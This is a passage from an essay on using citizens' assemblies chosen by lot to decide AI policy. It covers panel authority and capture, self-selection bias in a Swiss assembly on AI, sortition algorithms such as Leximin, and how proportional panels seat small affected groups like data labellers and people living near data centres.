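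Outside partners can reduce the risk. Meta ran its first forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. But an outside partner can't do much once the sponsor has set the question, and a partner that hopes for another contract has a reason not to embarrass the sponsor. A safer arrangement would have companies pay into a fund they can't withdraw from, and have an independent body choose the organisers, the question and the first speakers. That body would still have a lot of influence, so its members would need to be accountable to someone too.

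### Giving voters or a parliament the last word

Designers can answer many of these objections by limiting the panel's authority and leaving the final decision to voters or to officials whom voters can remove.

| Authority | Deference | Accountability | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A problem only if people treat the report as the final word | A minor problem, because officials remain responsible for the decision | Organisers and funders can slant the report, but bribing members gains little |
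| Agenda-setting | Voters or legislators can reject the proposal, but can't choose an option the panel left out | Nobody can punish members for a bad proposal | Lobbyists gain if the panel drops an option they dislike |
| Binding decision | Everyone outside the panel must accept the result | Nobody can remove the members or easily reverse their decision | A few votes may be worth a fortune |

Limiting a panel to advice does not fully protect it from lobbyists. Landa and Pevnick warn that if everyone trusts the advice without question, lobbyists have as much reason to corrupt the panel as they would if it made the decision itself. They would prefer people to treat the advice as useful but fallible evidence. This is a difficulty for Landemore and Tang's global assembly, which has no binding power and depends on rival governments believing it. The more Washington and Beijing relied on its advice,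 the more each could gain by influencing its members.

Referendums are the most popular link between panels and the public. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel studies a proposal already on the ballot and publishes its judgement, which voters may use or ignore. Even strong critics of rule by lot accept panels with more influence than Oregon's if voters have the final say. In a passage quoted in a comment on the blog post *Umbers* (2019), Umbers proposes an assembly on policies that affect people with cognitive disabilities, which would put its reforms to a referendum. Pénigaud de Mourgues writes that Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati would let a panel select and amend ballot measures, as long as citizens could start the process and vote on the result.

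Even with a referendum, the panel's choice of proposal matters. Suppose the typical voter wants a six-month pause on training larger models, and every voter prefers lengths closer to their own ideal. If the only alternative is no pause, a majority will vote for any pause shorter than 12 months. A panel that sympathised with the companies could propose one month, and a panel that feared AI could propose 11. Voters would approve either, although most would have preferred something close to six. The referendum rules out extreme proposals but still leaves the panel a lot of freedom.

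A parliament can amend a proposal as well as reject it. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a reply to Lafont, argues that people wouldn't defer blindly to a chamber chosen by lot if its bills also had to pass an elected chamber, because the public could scrutinise them there. Paris has tried closer cooperation, and *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) argues that the city's permanent assembly produces more durable policies because citizens and legislators write them together.

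The drawback is that politicians can weaken whatever they dislike, as they did with the proposals of France's climate convention. Reversing the roles doesn't solve this. Landa and Pevnick point out that if a parliament writes the law and a panel can only approve or veto it, the parliament need only offer something slightly better than the existing law, which in the example of the pause could mean a pause of one week.

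There is no global electorate or parliament, so a global assembly on AI would have to send its proposals to national parliaments. Parliaments in countries without frontier AI companies would have little to enforce.

### Why proportionality doesn't answer these objections

Ebadian and Micha's theorems concern only who gets a seat. They don't address the objections to giving assemblies authority, which are about what members do once seated and what everyone else can do about it.

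The proofs assume that the distances between people are fixed. If deliberation changes a member's views, a person who was close to that member before the assembly may be far from them by the end. A close representative can also be outvoted. The group of 100 in a population of 1,000 could get all four of its seats, lose by 36 to 4 and still have to obey the decision.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove bounds for a panel's decisions, but these bounds don't fill this gap because they assume that the panel picks the best option for its own members. A member who votes to benefit a future employer breaks that assumption, however typical they were when selected.

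An organiser can capture an assembly without changing its membership. Suppose FairGreedyCapture selects a panel of 40, and either of two organisers could run the assembly. One would invite critics of the AI companies and ask whether to pause training. The other would invite only the companies' own researchers and ask how to label chatbots. The same 40 people could reach very different conclusions depending on the organiser, and the proof that the panel is proportional would be equally valid in both cases.

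## What happens when most people decline the invitation

Ebadian and Micha assume in their theorems that everyone the lottery picks will serve, but usually 95% or more of the people invited decline or never answer. Organisers then have to draw the panel from the volunteers, so whatever makes some people more willing to serve than others also affects who is on the panel.

### An assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland

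EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva held an assembly on AI in November 2025. The Swiss statistical office drew 7,000 addresses at random from the country's French-speaking areas, balanced by age and sex, and the organisers invited the people selected to answer a questionnaire about AI. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 people answered, and 177 of them, about 2.5% of those invited, offered to attend for four days. The organisers gave 40 people a seat.

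| | Replied (734) | Volunteered (177) | Took a seat (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Political left (0–3) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Political right (8–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Lives in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The political scale runs from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right). The percentages leave out people who didn't place themselves on it: 71 of those who replied, 16 of the volunteers and three of the members.

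About 27% of the graduates who replied volunteered to take part, compared with 22% of other respondents. Among respondents who gave a political position, about 15% of those on the right volunteered, compared with 25% of the rest. Vaud's share rose sharply, probably because EPFL is there and residents had less far to travel.

The organisers used a weighted draw to counter these differences. They sorted the volunteers by age, sex, education and political position, and set targets for each category using population statistics and the replies they had received. They then adjusted each volunteer's probability of selection to come as close as possible to all the targets. When someone selected declined or couldn't come, they drew a replacement from the other volunteers in the same way. Unlike quotas, which every panel must meet, targets of this kind hold only on average.

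The weighting more than corrected the volunteers' skew towards graduates, as the panel had a smaller share of graduates than the 734 respondents. The targets came partly from population statistics, so this suggests graduates had also been more likely to answer the questionnaire. The weighting was less effective for politics. Of the 37 members who gave a position, three were on the right, compared with about four if the panel had matched the respondents. A difference of one person could easily be chance, but the left's share also grew at both stages.

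None of these figures covers the 6,266 people who never answered. The EPFL AI Center attributes the low response partly to short deadlines and partly to the technical topic, which may have discouraged people who felt they didn't know enough about AI. Still, 53% of respondents described themselves as not very or not at all familiar with AI. But only 13% had used no AI tool in the past year, and the share among people who didn't respond is unknown.

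The members met on two weekends. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center introduced the technology, and two members of the national parliament discussed regulation and digital sovereignty. The members then chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They want a federal office for AI, lasting public funding for AI research, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. They also want authors to be able to refuse to let AI use their work, an independent body to audit ethical standards, and a federal task force to fight cybercrime that AI makes worse.

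The members call in a preamble for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. But none of the proposals deals with how fast companies should develop more powerful models or when they may release them. In the survey, 63% of respondents had been very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable.

It is hard to tell how much the proposals reflect who volunteered. EPFL, the host, may also have influenced them, since the members named it as one possible recipient of the research funding. On the other hand, they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Even before the assembly began, 57% of survey respondents had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. On average, the members left with a more favourable view of AI than they had on arrival.

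### How a reluctant group loses seats

Suppose a tenth of a large population volunteers at half the rate of everyone else. Its share of the pool is

(0.1 × ½) / (0.1 × ½ + 0.9) = 5.3%

A plain lottery among the volunteers then gives the group 2.1 of 40 seats on average instead of 4.

| The group's rate of volunteering | Share of the pool | Average seats | Draws with no seat | Draws with fewer than 4 seats |
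|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as everyone else | 10% | 4 | 1.5% | 42% |
| Half | 5.3% | 2.1 | 11.5% | 84% |
| A quarter | 2.7% | 1.1 | 33.4% | 98% |

A group could plausibly accept the invitation at half the usual rate. Swiss respondents on the political right volunteered at roughly 60% of the rate of other respondents, and that figure excludes any difference in who answered the questionnaire.

The theorem that the plain lottery is in the ex ante core up to a factor of 4 still holds here, but only for the pool of volunteers. It limits how many volunteers would object to the panel on average, but not how many other people would. Suppose again that distances are 0 within the group and 1 to everyone else, and that q = 1. When the group has no seat, all of its members object, including those who never volunteered. A rival panel with one member needs the support of 2.5% of the population.

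If the group volunteers at half the usual rate, an average of 1.15% of the population objects. This is within the limit, so the lottery passes the test even though the group gets only about half its share of seats. At a quarter of the usual rate, 3.3% object, and the lottery fails at any approximation factor.

Making every panel proportional to the pool doesn't correct for groups accepting at different rates. FairGreedyCapture would guarantee two seats, but not four, to the group that accepts half as often. Turning the algorithm's balls into quotas can help, but only if organisers calculate the balls from data on the whole population.

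Bias can also arise before anyone declines. In the United States and the United Kingdom, organisers have no population register and use postal lists. Gölz, Maly and colleagues (2025) note in *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* that such lists underrepresent rural areas, Hispanic households and households that don't speak English, among others.

Each German municipality keeps its own register of residents. The organisers of a national assembly on nutrition wanted to send 20,000 letters to at most 80 municipalities while giving every resident the same chance of an invitation. They couldn't draw 80 municipalities in proportion to their size and send 250 letters to each, because some villages have fewer than 250 residents. Many municipalities also refuse to let organisers contact more than about 10% of their residents. Gölz and colleagues designed algorithms that select small municipalities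 more often but send them fewer letters each time. This equalises the chance of receiving a letter but doesn't affect who accepts.

### Giving reluctant people more weight

In *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) try to give everyone in the population the same overall chance of reaching the panel. Their method makes each volunteer's chance of selection inversely proportional to the probability that they would accept an invitation. A volunteer from a group that accepts 1% of invitations is therefore three times as likely to be selected as one from a group that accepts 3%.

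To fill k seats, volunteer i's chance has to be k/p(i) divided by the sum of 1/p(j) over everyone j in the pool. That sum is about r. Each invited person j joins the pool with probability p(j) and then adds 1/p(j), so each invitation adds 1 on average. Multiplying the chances of being invited, accepting and being selected gives

(r/n) · p(i) · k/(p(i) · r) = k/n

Differences in people's willingness to volunteer cancel out, so everyone has about the same chance of being selected. A rounding step then turns these chances into complete panels in which every category stays close to its share.

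Organisers don't know p(i), because they know the characteristics of the volunteers but usually not of the people who ignored the letter. To estimate it, Flanigan and colleagues compare the pool of volunteers with a survey of the general population, and assume that each characteristic multiplies a person's willingness by a fixed factor. The Swiss organisers had better data than most, because 557 people answered their questionnaire without volunteering, but the organisers still knew little about the other 6,266.

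Flanigan and colleagues tried their method on Climate Assembly UK, a panel of 110 people that met in 2020. The invitations reached an estimated 60,000 people, and 2.9% volunteered. Highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more willing than others, and the least willing type of person in the pool had an estimated 0.78% chance of accepting. In a simulated population with these rates, the method gave everyone a chance of selection close to k/n, the panel size divided by the population. Under the older algorithm the organisers had used, chances ranged from less than half of k/n to 1.3 times k/n.

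Weighting can't make up for having too few volunteers from a group. Climate Assembly UK should have had six or seven members who were not at all concerned about climate change, but the pool of volunteers contained only four. Flanigan and colleagues left this characteristic out of their main analysis, and say the organisers would have had to send many more invitations to represent it proportionally. The estimates of how likely people are to volunteer can also be wrong if the survey is unrepresentative, the pool is small or the model doesn't capture how people decide. If the estimate for a group is too high, its members get too little weight.

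### Equal chances among the volunteers

Most organisers rely on quotas rather than estimates of each person's willingness to take part. Suppose half the population has a degree, but the pool of volunteers has 70 graduates and 30 non-graduates. With 20 seats for each group, a graduate in the pool has a 29% chance of selection and a non-graduate 67%. This difference offsets graduates' greater willingness to volunteer and gives both halves of the population the same number of seats, though it looks unfair to the graduates in the pool.

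When several quotas apply, many different lotteries can satisfy them. Leximin, the algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021, first makes the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as the quotas allow. It then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on. In ten real assemblies, the volunteer least likely to be chosen under Leximin had between 26% and 65% of the average chance. The algorithm previously used by the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser, gave some volunteers almost no chance in nine of the ten. These were mostly people with several characteristics that were overrepresented in the pool.

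Leximin also makes it possible to hold the draw in public. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers converted its output into a list of 1,000 numbered panels and drew three digits from lottery machines. Volunteers could check beforehand how many panels they were on.

But Leximin makes chances more equal only among volunteers. Young non-graduates in the countryside may be especially rare in the pool, and separate quotas for age, education and region can be filled without them. The 2020 method would give them extra weight if the estimates of their willingness to take part were right.

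### Making every valid panel equally likely

Leximin can give each volunteer the intended chance of a seat using only a small number of panels, and it never selects the others. As a result, two volunteers might each have a good chance of a seat but no chance of serving together. De Azevedo and Gölz designed an algorithm that gives every panel meeting the quotas an equal chance of selection.

Organisers could give every valid panel, meaning one that meets the quotas, the same chance of selection by drawing 40 volunteers at random and starting again whenever the panel missed a quota, but this would take far too long. The algorithm gets the same result by counting panels. It goes through the volunteers one at a time and works out how many valid panels are still possible with and without the next person. If 300 of the remaining 1,000 panels include that person, it seats them with a probability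 of 30%. When there are too many quotas to count in this way, the algorithm counts the panels that meet some of them and redraws until the panel also meets the rest.

The selection method produced a panel within 20 minutes in 78 of 86 real cases. The other eight cases all had quotas on at least eight characteristics, and most needed a large panel.

De Azevedo and Gölz tested how well the panels covered combinations of characteristics, such as education, income and region together. Their algorithm scored 0.914 on a normalised count of the distinct combinations on each panel, and Leximin scored 0.823. They also removed the quotas for one characteristic at a time and checked how often the panel met them anyway. Leximin often had no chance of meeting the removed quotas, because none of the few panels it used met them. Their algorithm was more likely to meet them, although the probability was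 sometimes still tiny.

The drawback is that volunteers who fit into many valid panels have a better chance of being selected than those who fit into few. In the 47 assemblies where the methods could be compared, the least likely volunteer had on average a 3.4% chance, compared with 8.0% under Leximin. A second version of the algorithm aims for Leximin's chances but spreads them over as many panels as possible. It scored 0.910 for combinations but handled only 48 of the 86 cases.

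These tests measure how well each algorithm samples from a given pool. Apart from meeting the quotas, a uniform draw stays as close as possible to a plain lottery among the volunteers. So if the pool has too few people who distrust AI, the panel will probably have too few as well.

### Members who drop out

Some members drop out between the draw and the first session, and this can unbalance a panel that met every quota. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) compared dropout rates in three American and 22 Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with the least education and people in insecure housing dropped out more often. In Britain, younger and less educated people were also less willing to volunteer.

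Organisers therefore keep alternates in reserve, but they have to choose them before they know who will drop out. Some select a second panel in the same way as the first. Assos and colleagues instead estimate each member's risk of dropping out from past assemblies, simulate 300 possible sets of dropouts, and choose the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. If the estimated risks are correct, a reserve half the size of the panel works as well as drawing on the whole pool.

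The estimates were accurate for only one of the three American assemblies. Even when the method treated every member as equally likely to drop out, it did better overall than the usual approaches, because it selected alternates for their combinations of characteristics. An assembly on AI might have to treat members the same way, because if a technical topic makes some people less likely to turn up, past assemblies on other subjects are a poor guide to who they will be.

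Assos and colleagues choose the best alternates without a lottery, so a volunteer with the wrong combination of characteristics may have no chance of becoming one. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* offers a method that retains some equality. Organisers choose a panel that can withstand dropouts from the start, and keep every volunteer's chance of selection between a minimum and a maximum. They can also prepare for errors in the dropout estimates and for members who drop out together, for example because of bad weather.

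Data from six Australian assemblies suggest that keeping people's chances of selection nearly equal leads to larger quota violations. Removing all limits on those chances reduced the worst violation of a quota by between 30% and 80% of that quota's maximum, or three to eight seats for a quota with a maximum of ten.

### Attitudes that the quotas miss

Suppose half the population is wary of AI and wary people volunteer half as often as everyone else, and that both are true at every age, in every region and at every level of education. A third of the volunteers in every category will then be wary, so quotas for age, region and education can't correct the imbalance, whichever algorithm organisers use. Weighting people by how willing others of the same age, region and education are estimated to be to volunteer fails for the same reason. A panel of 40 will have about 13 wary members on average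 instead of 20.

Attitudes vary with age, education and political party, so organisers might hope that quotas for these will balance attitudes indirectly. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested whether this works for concern about climate change. They treated 1,151 British survey respondents as a pool and drew 250 panels of 40 by each of four methods, using Leximin for the methods with quotas. They measured how far each panel's levels of concern differed from the pool's. An error of 0.1 means that, to match the pool, a panel would have to give 10% of its seats, or four out of 40, to people with a different level of concern.

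| Method | Average error | Equivalent in seats |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lottery | 0.0939 | 3.8 |
| Quotas for seven demographic characteristics | 0.0945 | 3.8 |
| Quotas for the same characteristics and party | 0.0910 | 3.6 |
| Quotas for all of these and climate concern | 0.0353 | 1.4 |

Party quotas made hardly any difference, despite a moderate correlation between party and climate concern. This was an easy test, because each panel had to match only the pool it was drawn from. A real panel would also carry over any difference between the pool and the population.

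The public may care more about the attitudes that quotas leave out than about the characteristics they include. Kalayci and colleagues also asked people in Britain which of two imaginary candidates would represent them better in an assembly. When the topic was climate change, a difference in concern about it put respondents off more than any demographic difference did, but less than a difference in party.

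The obvious solution is a quota for attitudes to AI. The Swiss organisers could have set one, because their questionnaire asked about these attitudes, but they weighted the draw only by age, sex, education and politics. Of the 734 respondents, 37% viewed AI positively, about 30% were neutral and 31% viewed it negatively. A panel of 40 in these proportions would have about 12 members with a negative view. But only a tenth of the people invited replied. If those who distrust AI were more likely to ignore a letter from a technical university, a quota of 12 would be too low. To set it properly, organisers would need a survey with a much higher response rate.

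People can also lie about their attitudes more easily than about their age. A company or campaign group could tell its supporters to claim whichever attitude was rarest among the volunteers. Earlier research that de Azevedo and Gölz cite shows that, under Leximin, people who misreport their characteristics can raise their chances of selection almost to certainty as the pool grows. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that, under certain assumptions about the pool, no method limits such manipulation better than drawing uniformly from all valid panels.

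Sending more letters would bring in more volunteers, but a third of them would still be wary of AI. That share would rise only if wary people became more willing to accept. The Swiss organisers' explanation for their low response suggests two cheap changes to try. They could set a longer deadline and tell people in the letter that they don't need to know anything about AI to take part.

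## Which affected groups a proportional panel would seat

When quotas and weights work, each group's share of the panel matches its share of the population. But AI harms some people much more than others, and a small group that suffers serious harm may have a good claim to more than a proportional share of the seats.

### How large a group must be

Under the core, a group can claim a seat on a panel of k people only if it has at least n/k members, where n is the population. That is 2.5% of the population for a panel of 40, and 1% for a panel of 100. In a world assembly of 1,000, a group would need about eight million people. Ireland, with around 5.4 million, would be too small, and a plain lottery would leave it out about half the time.

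A group that makes up 1% of the population gets no seat in 67% of plain lotteries for a panel of 40, and in 37% for a panel of 100. Reducing this risk to 5% takes about 300 seats. Proportional panels guarantee a seat only to groups above the threshold.

The table applies this arithmetic to five groups that AI affects. The last two columns show how many seats each group would get in proportion to its share of the population.

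| Group | Size | US panel of 100 | World assembly of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who label data for AI | Nearly 200,000 in the US, "millions" worldwide | 0.06 | Less than 1, unless there are over 8 million |
| US customer service representatives | Just under 3 million | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| People near a data centre | 38% of Americans, up to 343 million people worldwide | 38 | 41 |
| Children under 18 | Just over a fifth of Americans, about 30% of the world | 21, if they could serve | 300, if they could serve |
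| People outside the US and China, where most frontier AI companies are based | About four-fifths of the world | 0 | 790 |

Data labellers tag text, images and sound so that AI models can learn from them. The American figure, for 2024, comes from Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025). Scale AI, a data-labelling company, commissioned that study, according to The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025). The worldwide figure comes from GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study for Germany's development agency, which finds that most of these workers live in poorer countries. A proportional American panel would need about 1,700 members to give the country's labellers one seat.

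An American occupation needs 3.4 million workers to fill one seat on a panel of 100, and only a handful are that large. Customer service representatives, one of the larger occupations whose work AI can do, fall just short. Workers in occupations exposed to AI could claim many seats if they counted as a single group, but a translator and a call-centre worker may have little in common except that AI threatens both their jobs.

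People who live near data centres seem likely to get seats on a proportional panel, but how many depends on what counts as near. Seets and Radde (2026), in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, found that 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data centre, or 42% including planned ones. Fortune (2026) repeated the 38% figure, but its headline said only 8% live near one. On a panel of 100, those shares would give them 38 seats or eight. The worldwide figure of 343 million people comes from a study of how data centres warm the land up to six miles away, which Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Data centers are so hot their 'heat island' effect is raising temperatures*.

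The group is smaller still if it is defined as pupils at schools near data centres. According to The 74's *Nearly 1,900 U.S. Public Schools Within a Mile of a Data Center*, 1,878 schools, about 2% of the country's public schools, are within a mile of an existing or approved data centre. If these schools are of average size, they have almost a million pupils, or 0.3% of the population. Defining the group more closely around the people with the most to lose therefore reduces its seats on a proportional panel.

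### Outside the population or too few within it

A panel may include no children or data labellers. Children would be due 21 of 100 seats based on their share of the American population, but organisers draw only from adults. American labellers are eligible, but there are too few of them to be due a seat.

Labellers and children also differ mathematically, because the preference count V(P, P′, α) includes only people in the population. Labellers count towards it, although they can't reach the threshold by themselves. Because children aren't counted, an adults-only panel can be in the exact core however badly it represents them.

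Foreigners would also be excluded. Frazier's proposed council of 100 Americans would choose constitutions for models that people use all over the world, but a Kenyan would have no chance of a seat. State borders can exclude people too. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center created a cross-state air pollution hotspot* (2026) describes pollution that crossed from one state into another. If the state with the data centre held an assembly about the turbines, some of the people breathing the exhaust would be ineligible because they live in the other state.

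Organisers can include outsiders by drawing from a larger population, but small groups then make up a smaller share of it. America's labellers are 0.06% of the US population and 0.002% of the world's. Adding seats would help groups that are too small, but not people outside the population. People who haven't been born yet may have the most at stake in a decision about catastrophic risk, but neither change helps them, so someone else has to speak for them.

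### Who counts as affected

The usual argument for including outsiders is the all-affected-interests principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. One goal of the Citizens' Track on AI is a weaker version of this, that community decisions about AI be "informed by everyone who they affect". That wording would allow affected people to give evidence without having a vote.

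Goodin and other political theorists have pointed out a circularity in the principle. Whom a decision affects depends on what the decision is, and that depends on who makes it. Suppose an assembly is considering whether to allow a data centre on a particular site. This seems to affect the neighbours and anyone who shares their air or electricity supply, but if the assembly can move the project to another county, the people there also had an interest in the decision from the start.

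An organiser who used a map of existing data centres to find affected people would mostly invite urban residents, and would probably miss many of the people who live near planned sites. Seets and Radde found that 87% of America's operating data centres are in urban areas, while 67% of the planned ones are in rural areas and 39% are in counties that have none yet.

Counting everyone any possible decision could affect avoids the circularity, but for frontier AI this probably means counting everyone in the world. A narrower rule that counts only the people a decision binds could exclude everyone a model might endanger. If an assembly forbids a training run, for example, the decision binds only the company, so only the company would have a say.

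The principle also doesn't specify how much influence each person should have. If the assembly is deciding how much risk of catastrophe to accept, nearly everyone has their life at stake, and equal chances of a seat seem right. If it is deciding what an AI company must pay its data labellers, equal chances would fill the panel mostly with people who have little at stake. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey have argued that people should have power in proportion to their stakes, which would justify giving labellers more seats in the second case but not the first.

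### Characteristics that could detect exposure to AI

Organisers can't check whether a panel includes affected people unless they record the right characteristics. Suppose they calculate the distance between people from age, sex and education. Two 27-year-old women in Nairobi both have degrees, but one labels images of corpses and the other works in a bank. The distance between them is 0, so if the banker has a seat, the labeller has a q-cost of 0 for q = 1 and counts as perfectly represented.

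Data labellers are especially hard to find using these characteristics because they resemble the people assemblies already attract. GIZ describes most of them as between 20 and 35, often with a degree. In the United States, 84% of the labellers Oxford Economics surveyed had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the overall workforce. A quota that gives more seats to non-graduates therefore doesn't help most labellers get seats.

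Asking about people's jobs would help only if organisers worded the question carefully. Oxford Economics found that 94% of American labellers also had other professional or academic activities, so many would probably name a different occupation. GIZ reports that Uber began offering labelling tasks to its drivers in 12 Indian cities in 2025, and these workers would presumably call themselves drivers. Participants in GIZ's African consultation said companies don't tell labellers what the data is for, so some may not know they work on AI. Organisers would find more labellers by asking "Has anyone paid you to tag, record or check data in the past year?" than by asking "What is your occupation?"

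Some of the characteristics usually used to select a panel are better than others at bringing in people who live near data centres. EDGI's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* found that people living within a mile of the American data centres it examined were disproportionately people of colour but usually not disproportionately poor. A quota for race would therefore make the panel slightly more likely to include one of these neighbours, but a quota for income probably wouldn't.

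A better measure is the distance from a person's home to the nearest existing or planned data centre. Organisers who send invitations by post already have the address, so nobody can improve their chances of selection by lying about where they live. But distance may not predict people's opinions well. Seets and Radde found that Americans within five miles of a data centre had much the same views as everyone else about how data centres affect the environment, energy costs and local jobs.

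This could be because five miles is too far for most people to notice the noise or fumes, or because exposure may have little bearing on opinion. If so, recording exposure would do little to help an organiser match the panel to public opinion, but it would greatly help one who wants members with first-hand knowledge of living beside a data centre, even if those members disagree about whether it should be there.

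Organizers could also usefully ask people whether their employer uses AI for tasks they used to do, and whether they are raising children. In a global assembly, it would also matter whether a person's country has any power over a frontier AI company. These answers are harder to check than an address.

The weight of each characteristic also matters. With five equally weighted characteristics, exposure to AI accounts for a fifth of the maximum distance. With 250, as in the British data that Ebadian and Micha used, it accounts for only 0.4% and has almost no effect on whom the algorithm selects.

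If the metric gives enough weight to exposure, an exposed group is guaranteed seats once it is large enough to fill one, which on a 40-seat panel means 2.5% of the population. Suppose 8% of the population lives near a data centre and the metric considers only exposure. FairGreedyCapture then guarantees the group at least three of the 40 seats, while a plain lottery gives it none in 3.6% of draws. But even a perfect metric can't guarantee a seat to labellers, who make up 0.06% of the population and so fall below the threshold.

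### Seven ways to treat a small group

Suppose a city of 100,000 people holds an assembly of 40 on a proposed data centre, and 1,000 residents live next to the site. These neighbours are 1% of the city, so their proportional share is 0.4 of a seat. The table compares the plain lottery with six ways of giving the neighbours more influence.

| Method | A neighbour's chance of a seat | Anyone else's chance | Does a neighbour get a seat? |
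|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lottery | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,500 | In 33% of draws |
| One reserved seat | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,538 | Always |
| Ten times the weight for each neighbour | 1 in 273 | 1 in 2,725 | In 98% of draws |
| Plain lottery, plus a separate panel of 40 neighbours | 1 in 2,500, plus 1 in 25 for the separate panel | 1 in 2,500 | In 33% of draws for the main panel |
| Plain lottery, with neighbours as witnesses | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,500 | In 33% of draws |
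| Three proportional panels in succession | 1 in 833 over the series | 1 in 833 over the series | On at least one of the three |
| Federated assembly | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,500 | In 40% of draws |

Reserving one seat for the neighbours makes each of them about two and a half times as likely to serve as anyone else. This inequality is greater for smaller groups. If an American panel of 100 reserved a seat for data labellers, each labeller would have 17 times the usual chance of serving.

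Reserving a seat for a small group deliberately makes people's chances of selection less equal across the whole population, whereas ordinary quotas give volunteers unequal chances only to make up for some groups volunteering less than others.

Reserving one of an American panel's 100 seats lowers everyone else's chance of selection by only about 1%. But other groups will ask for the same treatment. If the organisers reserved 20 seats, everyone else's chance would fall by about 20%, and a group would need 4.25 million people to claim an ordinary seat instead of 3.4 million. Somebody would also have to choose the 20 groups, which the core does not require. The labeller who got a reserved seat would have to speak for 200,000 people and could lose every vote by 99 to 1.

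**Weighting by stake.** Organisers could instead give each person a chance in proportion to how much the decision affects them. If s(i) is the stake of person i and S is the total of everyone's stakes, the chance of a seat is

k · s(i) / S

With ten times the stake of other residents, the neighbours get 3.7 seats on average, and everyone else's chance falls by about 8%.

The core can be adapted to count stakes instead of people. A rival panel P′ would need supporters whose stakes total at least |P′| · S/k, instead of at least |P′| · n/k supporters. FairGreedyCapture would start each person with a probability of k · s(i)/S, and its factor of 6 would still hold as long as nobody's probability exceeded 1. The proof depends on a group's total probability and doesn't require its members to have equal probabilities.

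Stakes are hard to measure. Neighbours of a data centre would have to show how much worse noise is for them than a higher electricity bill is for other residents. People who profit from AI also have large stakes. An engineer whose savings are all in an AI company's shares could lose more from a pause than almost anyone else. Weighting every interest equally would give such people extra seats, but counting only harms from AI would commit the organisers to one side before the assembly met.

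A separate panel drawn only from the affected group gives its members a good chance of serving without changing the main lottery. In 2022, 35 children and teenagers in Ireland held their own assembly on biodiversity loss alongside the adult one. A separate panel is the most practical way to include people who are too young for the main panel or who live abroad.

One option that Connected by Data lists for AI would combine a global assembly chosen by lottery with self-organised community assemblies. Another would pay existing assemblies to consider AI questions within their subject. A standing climate assembly, for example, could consider AI's environmental effects. Neither would guarantee affected groups a vote in a central assembly. The authority that receives the reports decides how much weight to give each one, so a government could praise the labellers' report but follow the main panel's.

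**Witnesses.** The easiest solution is to have affected people testify, which doesn't change anyone's chance of a seat. This works best for groups with an organisation that can send someone. Nairobi's Data Labelers Association has about 800 members (AFP, 2025). Its vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, told AFP about days spent looking at dead bodies and crime scenes, with no mental health support. Forty members with no experience of such work would learn more from an hour with Kanyugi than from one randomly chosen labeller on the panel who was reluctant to speak.

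GIZ reports that non-disclosure agreements discourage many data labellers from describing their working conditions. An assembly that wanted their evidence would need to let them testify anonymously or get the companies to waive the agreements. One labeller's testimony is also a poor substitute for another's, because their pay varies widely. GIZ cites American contractors who earned about $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, while Kenyans doing similar work for the same company earned less than $2.

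Whether witnesses are enough depends on the question. How fast companies should develop frontier AI affects everyone, so there is a good case for keeping everyone's chance of selection equal and hearing from labellers and neighbours as witnesses. If the question is how companies should treat their labellers, a panel drawn from labellers makes more sense than a national one, which would almost certainly include none.

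### Waiting for a later panel

Kalaycı and Micha would let small groups add up their claims over several panels. After t panels of k members each, a group deserves a seat if it has at least n/(t · k) people, where n is the size of the population. In their example, each panel has four seats, so a group needs a quarter of the population to claim a seat on one panel. Over two panels it needs only an eighth, which is the size of each of the two smallest groups. If organisers ran two independent plain lotteries instead, each of these groups would be missing from both panels about a third of the time.

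In the city, the neighbours qualify for a seat after three panels, because 100,000/120 is 833. Permanent assemblies usually rotate their members every six to twelve months, so the neighbours might wait more than a year, and the city might have approved the data centre by then. Labellers would have to wait for the 17th American panel of 100, at least eight years after the first.

Kalaycı and Micha prove three guarantees for panels of equal size, and each involves a compromise:

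- **Every panel and the whole series.** Suppose a group deserves q seats on a panel and its members are at most r apart. The panel then has at least q members who are each within 26r of someone in the group. For all the panels combined, the limit is 6r. Everyone has a k/n chance of a seat on each panel. But there is no guarantee for the combined membership partway through the series.
- **Every panel and every running total.** This covers the combined membership after each new panel, but ensures only that a large enough group has one representative nearby. The approximation factor grows roughly fourfold with each panel in the series. For five panels, the bound in the proof is above 2,000.
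- **Running totals only.** The factor is 19 however long the series is, and it also holds for panels of different sizes. But any single panel may be unrepresentative.

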